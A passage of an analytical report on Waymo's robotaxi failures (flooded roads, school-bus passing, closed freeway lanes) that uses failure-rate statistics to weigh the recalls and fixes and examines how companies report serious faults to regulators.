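By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. It could also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. SFCTA adds that Waymo reported more training for its hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

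Marking the area is probably the most effective of these measures, because one decision can replace thousands of almost identical answers. Hiring twice as many agents would only double the number of requests they could handle. But a mistake in the marking would affect every car in the area. During the outage, for example, police directed traffic at some intersections, where treating the dark light as a four-way stop would have been wrong.

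Waymo wouldn't tell the supervisors how many extra staff it had hired for surges, and it couldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software. A 2024 state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. That should shorten dispatchers' time on hold, but it doesn't reduce a car's wait for advice.

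Smith also raises the possibility of a power cut that disables the mobile networks. The cars would then get no remote assistance, however many agents were on duty. Companies told Markey's office that if a car can't reach an agent in time, it will often seek a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. In a city-wide failure, hundreds of cars might have to find somewhere to pull over at the same time.

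### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo pauses operations in San Antonio after empty vehicle swept into flooded* (2026). An empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road, and the water swept it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

This incident led Waymo to recall 3,791 vehicles. In its recall filing, which NHTSA published, Waymo said the defect may cause its cars to slow but not stop on higher-speed roads when they detect a flooded lane they might not be able to cross. The software detected the hazard but responded badly, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

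Waymo left the space for the cause blank. One possible explanation is that the software required stronger evidence before stopping in the lane of a fast road, because stopping there is itself dangerous. If so, making the car stop for any standing water could lead to more rear-end crashes.

As an interim remedy, Waymo introduced weather controls and map changes the same day. These made its cars less likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road. The recall filing lists no change to what a car does once it detects water, although Electrek (2026) described the recall as an over-the-air software fix.

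The final remedy was still in development when its status was last confirmed on 11 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

#### The pauses that followed

On 20 May, a month after the interim remedy, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on North Avenue in Atlanta. Another car, carrying the journalist Rachael Knudsen, drove out of one pool of water and into a second a few minutes later. She told WSB-TV that the car hadn't slowed as much as she expected. The restrictions applied to higher-speed roads, and it isn't clear whether they should have covered these streets.

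Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). The company said it was working on more software safeguards, including tighter limits on access to areas where flash floods might occur.

At least five Waymo robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November, even though the company had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded intersection before Waymo's operators managed to move the car remotely to the right-hand lane. The company suspended the service after 11 a.m., when the streets had already flooded.

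Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) describes cars that stopped and blocked traffic, apparently because they could not drive through water or were programmed not to. This may mean that Waymo had changed its software to make the cars less likely to enter floodwater. But the April defect concerned faster roads, so the cars' behaviour on city streets is weak evidence that Waymo had corrected it.

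The following week, Waymo acted sooner, suspending its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of forecast storms and after several days of talks with the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A year earlier, in the week of the power cut, it had waited for an official flash flood warning before pausing service, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

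### Restricting the ODD

A company can reduce failures by lowering the number of encounters with a hazard or the chance of failing in each one. Restricting the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive, lowers the number of encounters. In an invented example, a fleet would encounter 1,000 flooded high-speed roads a year and drive into one in ten of them, or 100 in total. A restriction that keeps the fleet away from 90% of the floods would alone reduce that total to 10. A software fix that cuts the chance of driving in to one in 200 would alone reduce it to 5.

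| | Encounters a year | Chance of driving in | Cars in floods a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| Restriction only | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Software fix only | 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 5 |
| Both | 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.5 |

The restriction works almost as well as the fix here, and a company can apply it within hours, without knowing why the software failed. It also avoids the risk that a hurried software change will cause a new fault elsewhere. Waymo took this approach in spring 2026, when it restricted freeway driving while looking for the causes of its construction-zone failures.

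But the restriction depends on forecasts and maps. The 100 remaining encounters are with floods the company failed to predict, such as those from a sudden cloudburst or a burst water main. A company that has just entered a city may not know which roads flood first. Restricting driving whenever there is even a small chance of flooding avoids more of these encounters, but it also shuts down the service on many days when the roads stay dry.

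Cars already on the road when a restriction begins may have to drive through the hazard to reach the depot, or park on streets that could flood later. During the power cut, Waymo had its cars pull over and then brought them back in waves. Reducing the fleet before a storm also helps, but on 18 November enough cars were still on the road for several to get stuck.

A restriction also slows the collection of evidence that a fix works. By the zero-failure bound, a company needs about 600 encounters without a failure to show at 95% confidence that its cars drive into fewer than one in 200 of the floods they encounter. The unrestricted fleet in the example would reach 600 encounters in about seven months, but the restricted one would need six years. The company would therefore have to rely mainly on test tracks and simulation, and floods are especially hard to simulate.

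These drawbacks are acceptable for a few weeks after a dangerous failure, when the alternative is to leave the cars exposed to it. They are harder to accept permanently in places such as Houston and Atlanta, where heavy rain is common. If a car's response to water hasn't changed, it is still dangerous there whenever the forecast is wrong.

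## Checking whether a software fix worked

A restriction gives engineers time to change the software, but the company must then check whether the change worked. Since 2025, Waymo's cars have repeated two dangerous mistakes, passing stopped school buses and driving into closed freeway lanes, after the company sent out a correction.

A mistake can come back for four reasons:

| Explanation | What has happened | Evidence that would support it |
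|---|---|---|
| Incomplete fix | Updated cars still fail for the original reason | Logs from updated cars show the same fault |
| Different cause | Cars make the same mistake for another reason | Logs show a fault that the fix didn't address |
| New regression | A later software change has brought the mistake back | Failures start with one particular release |
| More exposure | The fleet meets the situation more often | There are more failures, but no more per encounter |

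A regression is a software change that makes behaviour worse in a situation the software handled before. Telling the four explanations apart requires the number of encounters, the software version on each car and a record of how the software reached its decision, because incident counts alone cannot distinguish them. The company usually holds all three pieces of information.

### How an update made cars pass school buses

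Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's account of how this feature went wrong. The feature was already in place when Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that release, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

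Two reasonable parts can combine badly, as in this example with invented numbers. The older feature might move the car whenever the estimated chance that it is blocking a bus exceeds 20%. If the old prediction method put that chance at 5% for a bus picking up children, the car stayed where it was. A new method could be more accurate across all traffic but put the chance at 25% in this situation, so the car would move. Engineers who tested only prediction accuracy would have seen an improvement.

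#### How tests can miss a regression

Engineers can look for regressions by running the old and new software through the same scenarios. Comparing the totals isn't enough, as this invented set of 10,000 scenarios shows:

| | New software passes | New software fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old software passes | 9,960 | 15 |
| Old software fails | 20 | 5 |

The old software fails 25 scenarios and the new software fails 20, but 15 of those 20 are scenarios that the old software passed. If all 15 involve school buses, the company should hold the release back, even though the total number of failures fell.

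A test also has to run long enough for the fault to appear. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for the bus, then drove on. A simulated run that ended after 15 seconds, or as soon as the car had stopped, would have counted as a pass, even though children may take a minute to board. Waymo hasn't explained publicly why its tests didn't catch the fault.

Releasing software gradually limits the damage from a fault but may not reveal it. In January 2026, Waymo said its fleet encountered school buses thousands of times a week. If there are 5,000 encounters a week and 5% of the cars have the new software, those cars would account for 250 of them. A fault that appears once in 500 encounters would have a 61% chance of causing no failures in the first week. Once every car had the software, the same fault would cause about ten failures a week.

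The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first event Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation.

The Atlanta incident, in which a car drove around a school bus, happened the same day, but Waymo explained it differently. A spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible. If so, the car needed better detection or more caution around a partly visible bus, and changing the priority given to blocked vehicles would not have helped.

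#### The hotfix and the recall

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing school buses with their stop arms out more often, and identified the fault. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it on the fleet in stages from 5 to 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The hotfix makes a car prioritize staying still for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way.

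Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, and the company filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 systems, all of which already had the update.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, or about 1.7 a week. It reported none for the period from 17 November to the filing date, which included about two and a half school weeks after allowing for Thanksgiving. At the earlier rate there would have been about four, and the chance of none would have been about 2%. This is fairly good evidence that the hotfix corrected the fault Waymo had found, but it depends on Waymo's judgement about which citations were related and on citations arriving promptly.

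The staged installation could have provided a better test. While half the cars have an update, both halves drive in the same weather and on the same school days. If the update makes no difference, each failure is equally likely to come from either half, and the chance that six failures all come from cars without the update is 1 in 64. Waymo could make this comparison with all the events its monitoring found in those 12 days, but it hasn't published one.

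### Violations after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted every illegal pass, whatever the cause. By 20 November, Waymo's cars had averaged 1.5 violations a week there since the start of the school year, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. The district had issued Waymo its 20th citation by 1 December. In a later filing, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least eight of Austin's 20 weren't linked to it.

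Five of the 19 incidents in the district's letter happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Those incidents may still have involved cars without the hotfix. Waymo told reporters in October that it had "developed and implemented improvements" for school buses, weeks before it began installing the hotfix. An update can exist for some time before a particular car receives it, so judging whether the hotfix worked requires knowing which software version each of the five cars was running.

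Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, within the hours that the district had asked Waymo to avoid, an empty Waymo car came towards a bus loading children on East Oltorf Street. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the next moments from video:

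1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three human drivers going the same way as the bus passed it in the next lane.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance agent: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another human driver passed the bus.
5. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out.
6. The human driver behind the Waymo car followed it past the bus.

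The software behaved correctly until it received the wrong answer, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it moved to clear the road for another vehicle. The hotfix might have worked as Waymo intended and still made no difference. A rule against moving while the car's own cameras show an extended stop arm would have helped only if the software had identified the arm with enough confidence. The query it sent suggests that it had not.

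NHTSA had already identified this weakness as a possible problem. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for the criteria that its software or a remote agent uses to decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. Waymo's answer wasn't due until 20 January.

The NTSB also mentions a Waymo car passing a bus on a special-needs route on 14 January, but gives no details. It hasn't determined a probable cause for any of the Austin incidents.

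### How many encounters a fix has to survive

A test of a fix needs a target failure rate, a definition of failure and a software version that doesn't change. Even if the target is one failure in 10,000 encounters, for example, a fleet that meets it and has 5,000 encounters a week would still illegally pass a bus once every two weeks on average.

The zero-failure bound, applied to encounters instead of miles, requires about 30,000 encounters without a failure to show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A test can also allow some failures if it is longer. For a test that allows four, the statistician first finds the expected number of failures, m, that would produce four or fewer only 5% of the time:

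e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + m⁴/24) = 0.05

The solution is 9.15. Dividing it by the target rate gives the length of the test, about 91,500 encounters.

| Failures allowed | Expected failures at the target rate (m) | Encounters needed | School weeks at 5,000 encounters a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30,000 | 6 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,400 | 9 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 63,000 | 13 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 91,500 | 18 |

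The short test is tempting, but a good fix often fails it:

| True failure rate after the fix | Chance of passing with no failures in 30,000 | Chance of passing with up to four in 91,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 52% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 55% | 96% |

A fix five times better than the target has only a 55% chance of passing the short test, so a single failure doesn't prove that the fix is bad. But after a failure, the company can't yet claim to have met the target.

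The company has to choose the length of the test in advance, because extending it after a failure raises the chance of passing a bad fix. If the company plans for 30,000 encounters but extends the test to 47,400 after one failure, the probability of wrongly passing a car that fails once in 10,000 encounters rises from 5% to 7.6%. If it extends the test again to 63,000 after a second failure, the probability rises to 9.4%.

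The software also has to stay the same for the whole test. Waymo replaced its August 2025 release after 11 weeks, which is long enough for the zero-failure test but not for the one that allows four failures.

#### What counts as a failure

Waymo's recall covers cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's information request is much broader. It covers any pass while a bus's stop arm is out, and also passes while the bus is starting to extend the arm, loading or unloading, or finishing. It makes no exception for cars that acted on a remote agent's advice.

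A fix can therefore meet its target under the recall's definition but miss it under NHTSA's, which is broader. A test of public safety should use NHTSA's definition, because the reason a car drives on makes no difference to a child crossing the road. Engineers still need the recall's definition to learn whether their change worked.

NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, the number missing from the public record. It could use that number to calculate a failure rate for each software release, because it also asked for the version on every car involved in an incident. A company that doesn't answer can be fined up to $27,874 a day per violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

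#### "Better than human drivers"

In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had improved the cars' performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). The last car had received the hotfix less than three weeks earlier.

Whether so little driving could support the claim depends on how often people pass stopped buses:

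| If human drivers illegally pass a bus once in | Encounters needed with no failures | Encounters needed with four failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 encounters | 300 | 915 |
| 1,000 encounters | 3,000 | 9,150 |
| 10,000 encounters | 30,000 | 91,500 |

At 5,000 encounters a week, Waymo could show in less than a day that it beats a human rate of 1 illegal pass per 100 encounters. Showing that it beats a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take at least six weeks. Officials' estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year isn't enough to determine which human rate is closer to the truth, because it leaves out the drivers who stopped. The count of five human drivers who passed the bus in Austin isn't enough either.

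The human benchmark may also be too lenient to reveal the fault. While the fault was active, Waymo's cars received about 1.7 related citations a week, or about one per 3,000 encounters if there were 5,000 encounters a week. Even if police and schools cited only a tenth of the violations, the cars would have illegally passed about one bus in 300. If human drivers illegally pass one in 100, the cars were already better than human drivers before the hotfix, so Waymo's claim would have been true whether or not the hotfix worked.

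Waymo's Safety Board considered human violation rates and still chose to recall the software. This was the right choice, because a fault that makes every car in a fleet likely to repeat the same illegal manoeuvre needs correcting even if human drivers make more mistakes.

#### "No citations since March"

In November 2026, Waymo said it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March, The Straits Times reported. That period is about 32 weeks long, but children were riding school buses for only about 20 of them, assuming an 11-week summer break and a few other holidays. At 5,000 encounters a week, that makes 100,000 encounters instead of 160,000.

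A citation also requires a camera or a witness, and someone who then acts on the evidence. The upper limit on the violation rate at 95% confidence therefore depends on the share of violations that lead to a citation:

highest plausible rate = 3 / (encounters × share cited)

| Share of violations cited | Highest plausible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 17,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 3,300 |
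| 1% | 1 in 330 |

Waymo's statement shows a rate below 1 in 10,000 only if at least 30% of violations lead to a citation. That seems likely in Austin, where buses have cameras that record passing cars, but much less likely in a district whose buses don't have cameras.

The statement is stronger as evidence of improvement. At Austin's earlier average of 1.5 violations a week, 20 school weeks would have produced about 30 citations. Waymo's count is zero, so the rate in Austin is probably now below 0.15 a week, at least 90% lower. This assumes that the district still cites Waymo in the same way and that the cars still drive as much near its buses. The district could easily check both assumptions, and its own count would be more convincing than Waymo's.

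### What NHTSA's recall query adds

When NHTSA opened its recall query in November 2026, it wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency wants to identify what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) gives this as the number Waymo reported updating, although the recall filing lists 3,067.

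A majority of incidents after the fix is consistent with the cars having improved, because the period after it was about four times as long. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the hotfix, and about 36 school weeks passed between then and the query. If the hotfix had cut the weekly number of incidents by 70%, those 36 weeks would still have had as many incidents as about 11 weeks at the old rate, which is more than in the nine weeks before.

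NHTSA's finding puts an upper limit on how well the hotfix can have worked. If the later incidents were spread over the whole year, the hotfix reduced the weekly number of incidents by less than 75%. If nearly all of them happened before April, as Waymo's statement about citations suggests, they fell within about 15 school weeks, and the reduction was less than 40%.

These limits assume that people were equally likely to report an incident before and after the hotfix. They probably became more likely to do so after Austin's district published its videos around 1 December and the NTSB began watching for more cases. The number of encounters may also have grown. Either change would make the hotfix look less effective than it was.

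NHTSA's finding and Waymo's statement can therefore both be true. The cars may have kept passing buses through the winter, until further changes reduced the violations in spring. In that case, Waymo solved most of the problem with those later changes rather than with the hotfix it had described as the remedy.

#### Which explanation fits

The violations of autumn 2025 began with a regression, according to Waymo's filing, but some had other causes. The evidence best supports a different cause for the violations after the hotfix. The wrong remote answer is a clear example. A car with corrected priorities could also fail if a bus's signals were out of view, as they were in Atlanta.

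The hotfix plainly didn't stop all cars from passing school buses, but it seems to have fixed the narrower problem of cars moving off to avoid blocking other vehicles, since there is little public evidence that updated cars kept doing this. No public document links the later incidents to a new regression, although ruling one out would require knowing the software versions. More exposure may explain part of the number of incidents, but it doesn't explain why the car drove past the bus in any of them.

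### Closed freeway lanes

In its recall filing, Waymo gave the school-bus fault a production period of 20 August to 5 November 2025. For the freeway fault, NHTSA's recall report 26E035 gives a period of March 2022 to May 2026. Waymo therefore treated the freeway fault as a long-standing weakness that became visible once its driverless cars began using freeways regularly, rather than as a regression.

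| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One car entered a planned construction zone in Phoenix | None listed until 20 April |
| 19 April | Five cars did the same | Restricted freeway driving until it had better measures for closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving until it found and addressed the causes |
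| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed lanes | Narrowed the ODD on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars did the same | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, then left all US freeways |

#### The failures in April and May

In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs marking the ramp as closed. Waymo responded with operational measures, including better awareness of and response to closures. These measures can work well for planned roadworks, because a company can obtain the schedule and keep its cars off the ramp.

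In the Bay Area a month later, the cars were already on the freeway when they drove between the cones that separated their lane from the closed one. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes video of a Bay Area couple who said their Waymo car sped through a construction zone with police following it.

One of the two possible causes Waymo gave was that a car steered between cones to avoid another hazard, which better information about closed ramps would not prevent. A different cause is therefore the best explanation for the recurrence in May. Both groups of incidents may have involved difficulty recognising roadworks, but the April measures addressed only part of that problem.

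#### Thirteen failures on three days

The 13 cars failed on only three days. Cars on the same route pass the same signs and cones and all run the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next probably will too.

This makes it harder to verify a fix, because the zero-failure bound assumes that encounters are independent. If 100 cars drive past one closure without trouble, they provide good evidence about that closure but very little about others. A common correction is:

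effective encounters = encounters / [1 + (cars per closure − 1) × correlation]

The correlation is 0 if each car's result is independent and 1 if every car at a closure does the same thing. With 30,000 encounters, 100 cars per closure and a correlation of 0.5, the data are equivalent to about 600 independent encounters. If no car fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 10,000 if all 30,000 encounters were independent.

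This is less of a problem with school buses, because they move on after each stop and few Waymo cars meet the same bus. For freeways, a company should report the number of distinct closures as well as the number of cars that passed them.

#### The June remedy

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, and every driverless car had it by 29 June. The software was better at recognising freeway construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in these zones, and gave remote agents more ways to help a car that had entered one.

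Slowing down inside the zone is a sensible addition because it reduces the danger even when the other changes fail. It also gives engineers a second result to test, since a car that enters a closed lane and slows straight away has done better than one that continues at speed, even though it failed to detect the closure in time.

Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, nine days after the first cars received the update. The restrictions had kept its driverless cars off freeways for most of that time, so the evidence for the return must have come mainly from simulation, test tracks or cars with a person at the wheel. Waymo hasn't published that evidence. The return seems to have been gradual, since on 29 July *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described it as beginning.

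#### The failures in autumn

Waymo's next recall filing listed eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November, according to Rivers. The cars failed to recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, Tiền Phong reports. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the ODD to make its cars less likely to encounter closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into a construction zone marked with cones. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

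The three construction-zone entries happened in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to a California DMV account quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Around the same time, another Waymo car tried to overtake police running a traffic break, in which a patrol car holds back all the traffic behind it. Rivers reports that the Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

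The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, and called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". By 17 November, Waymo had stopped freeway driving throughout the United States. According to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, the company had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

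Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November for 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The interim remedy is to keep the vehicles off freeways. Waymo was still working on the final remedy at the end of November, and there was no news of a return to freeways in the first days of December.

#### Why the autumn failures happened

The best-supported explanation is that the fix was incomplete. The June software was meant to help cars recognise construction zones better, but in the autumn updated cars still failed to recognise lanes closed by cones. Waymo hasn't published the logs needed to tell whether the same part of the software was at fault both times.

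The narrower ODD was also an incomplete interim measure, as the three incidents on 9 November show. If roadworks begin early or a crew closes an extra lane, the car has to recognise the cones by itself.

Unlike a construction zone, a traffic break has no cones, signs or fixed location, and the patrol car is moving. A car could handle every construction zone correctly and still try to overtake the patrol car. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it may not have applied here.

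The timing raises the possibility of a new regression. Waymo's list starts on 1 October, 98 days after its cars began returning to freeways, and all 11 incidents fall within the next 39 days. If incidents had been equally likely on every day since the return, the chance of all 11 falling in that period would have been about one in a million. But the cars probably didn't fail independently, and if the 11 incidents came from only five closures, the chance would have been about 1 in 500.

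More freeway driving could explain much of the remaining difference. If 60% of the freeway driving since June was in those last 39 days, the chance for five closures rises to about 8%. That would require daily freeway mileage to be nearly four times as high in autumn as in summer, which is possible after a gradual return. Waymo may also have left earlier incidents out of the list. Monthly freeway mileage and the software version on each car would show whether a release in September made the cars worse.

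#### What a return to freeways would require

The DMV hasn't published a failure rate that Waymo must meet before its cars can return. Waymo could test the fix safely with a person at the wheel who takes over whenever the car heads into a closed lane. Engineers would count each takeover as a failure.

Such a test can expose a poor fix quickly. If 20 supervised cars each meet three new closures a night, they cover 300 closures in five nights. If there are no failures, the failure rate is below 1 in 100 closures at 95% confidence. Software that failed at one closure in 20 would almost certainly fail at least once in those 300.

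Proving that a fix works takes far longer. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 closures, the same cars would need to handle 30,000 closures without a failure, which would take 500 nights. Waymo could use more cars and stage closures on a test track. It could also add simulation, if it can show that simulated cones and patrol cars cause the same mistakes as real ones. It should start with the recordings from April, May and the autumn, because software that still enters those lanes in simulation isn't ready for the road.

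## How companies report serious failures

Most of what the public knows about Waymo's school-bus and freeway faults comes from documents that Waymo wrote. Federal rules require some of these documents and the company publishes others by choice, but it decides how much to explain in both.

### The documents and their rules

| Document | Who requires it | What it must contain | What the company can leave out | Who checks it |
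|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash report | NHTSA, through its Standing General Order | Basic facts about one crash | Up to three fields, if it claims confidentiality | NHTSA, using police reports, press coverage and complaints |
| Part 573 recall report | Federal regulation, once the company or NHTSA finds a safety defect | The vehicles, the defect, its history and the remedy | In practice, the cause and any tests of the remedy | NHTSA, which can open a recall query |
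| Company statement | Nobody | Nothing | Whatever it likes | Reporters, if they can get other evidence |
| Safety data page | Nobody | Nothing | Whatever it likes | Outside researchers, as far as they have data |
| Commissioned review | Usually nobody | Whatever the company and the reviewer agree | Whatever it likes, if it publishes the review at all | Nobody routinely |

#### Crash reports

Before NHTSA's crash-reporting order took effect in 2021, the agency learned of automated vehicle crashes from the press, the police or companies that chose to report them, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The order now covers 106 named companies, which must report a crash on a public road if the automated system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

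NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives a company five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing. Milder crashes go into a report the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the automated car hit something, or it was the only vehicle involved.

The deadline starts when the company hears of a crash, even if the only source is a news report or an unverified claim from a customer. The company may also have to report a crash in which its car touched nothing, for example if the car brakes suddenly and two other vehicles collide as a result.

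Companies must file an update when they learn material new information about a crash they had to report within five days. NHTSA expects updates to only about 4% of five-day reports on automated driving systems (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). It estimates that each report takes two hours: one for an engineer, and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and an information manager. The public record of a serious crash is therefore usually an account that a few people wrote quickly, before anyone had finished investigating.

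A company can claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was within its ODD, and the written narrative. It has to support the claim with a letter and a certificate, and in the narrative it has to put brackets around the specific words it wants to hide. NHTSA can reject the claim, but until it does, the public sees only a notice of redaction.

NHTSA received fourteen comments when it proposed to continue the order in 2026. Some asked for fleet mileage, near-miss reports or independent verification, and NHTSA declined all three. It said that the order was an early-warning system, which it hadn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that verification would delay the reports. The agency can still demand mileage during an investigation.

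That division of labour is reasonable for NHTSA, but it doesn't help anyone else. Waymo's answers about its driving in school zones, for example, aren't public. Even counting crashes takes care, because NHTSA warns on its data page that several companies may report the same crash with different details.

The current order runs until April 2028. NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to ask for mileage data.

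#### Recall reports

The rules for recalls predate driverless cars. Under NHTSA's regulation *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015 edition), a manufacturer must file a report within five working days after it or NHTSA determines that a defect affects safety. The first report only has to name the company, identify the vehicles and describe the defect. The company can add other details once it has confirmed them, including a chronology of the main events and a description of the remedy.

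The items about the defect, its history and its remedy do not explicitly require companies to state the cause. NHTSA's form has a space for the cause, but companies can leave it blank, as Waymo did for the flooded roads.

When a manufacturer reports that a vehicle does not meet a federal safety standard, the regulation requires it to provide the results and dates of the tests it considered. This requirement does not apply to defect reports. NHTSA has only begun work on performance standards for automated driving, so a fault in how a car drives will normally count as a defect, and the company can describe the remedy without showing that it works.

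The rules on correcting filings have a similar gap. A manufacturer has to amend its filing if the number of vehicles or the remedy changes, but NHTSA doesn't list the chronology or the defect description among the parts that need amending. The original filing can therefore stay as it is even if updated cars keep failing in the same way.

#### Documents that nobody requires

A press statement often appears first and reaches the most people. The company chooses which facts to include, and reporters seldom have the logs to check them. Waymo's safety data page is much more useful because it includes the mileage missing from the crash reports. But it gives averages for whole cities, which don't show a rare fault.

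In a commissioned review, a company hires a law firm or engineering consultancy to investigate the company itself. The reviewers can read internal messages and interview employees, which gives them better evidence than almost any other outsider has. However, the company pays them, agrees on the questions with them and decides whether to publish the findings. The best-known example in this industry is the review Cruise commissioned after its October 2023 crash.

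### The gate-and-chain recall

On 12 May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles because its cars had driven into gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists the cause as "NR", for "not reported".

In its filing, Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected objects or responded to them, which could describe almost any collision with a stationary object. A car that hits a thin chain may need better perception to detect it, or a different rule if it detected the chain but judged that it could drive through. An engineer at another company couldn't tell from the filing which of these problems to test for.

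The chronology is better:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2022 to 25 April 2024 | Seven collisions that NHTSA later asked about |
| 13 May 2024 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 28 February to 11 December 2024 | Nine more collisions, which Waymo disclosed to NHTSA |
| 7 November to 26 December 2024 | Waymo installs the corrected software on its fleet |
| 1 May 2025 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
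| 12 May 2025 | Waymo files the report |

The last known collision happened while Waymo was installing the update, but Waymo didn't state whether that car had the old or new software. The collision shows that the fix was incomplete only if the car had the new software.

Waymo wrote that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gave no rate before or after. Outsiders can estimate the earlier rate at about one every 3 million miles, since the 16 collisions happened within the roughly 50 million miles that the IIHS study covers. To show at 95% confidence that the rate had fallen by at least 90%, Waymo would need about 94 million miles without another such collision.

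Waymo has driven about 220 million miles since the end of 2024. At the rate before the update, that would have produced around 70 collisions with gates and chains, so the actual number would show how well the update worked. At the time of filing, Waymo had more than four months of driving with the whole fleet updated and could have included the count for that period.

Waymo's filing on the 16 collisions is short, possibly because none of them injured anyone. The company wrote it a year after NHTSA began asking questions, so its brevity was not due to haste.

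### Uber and the death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

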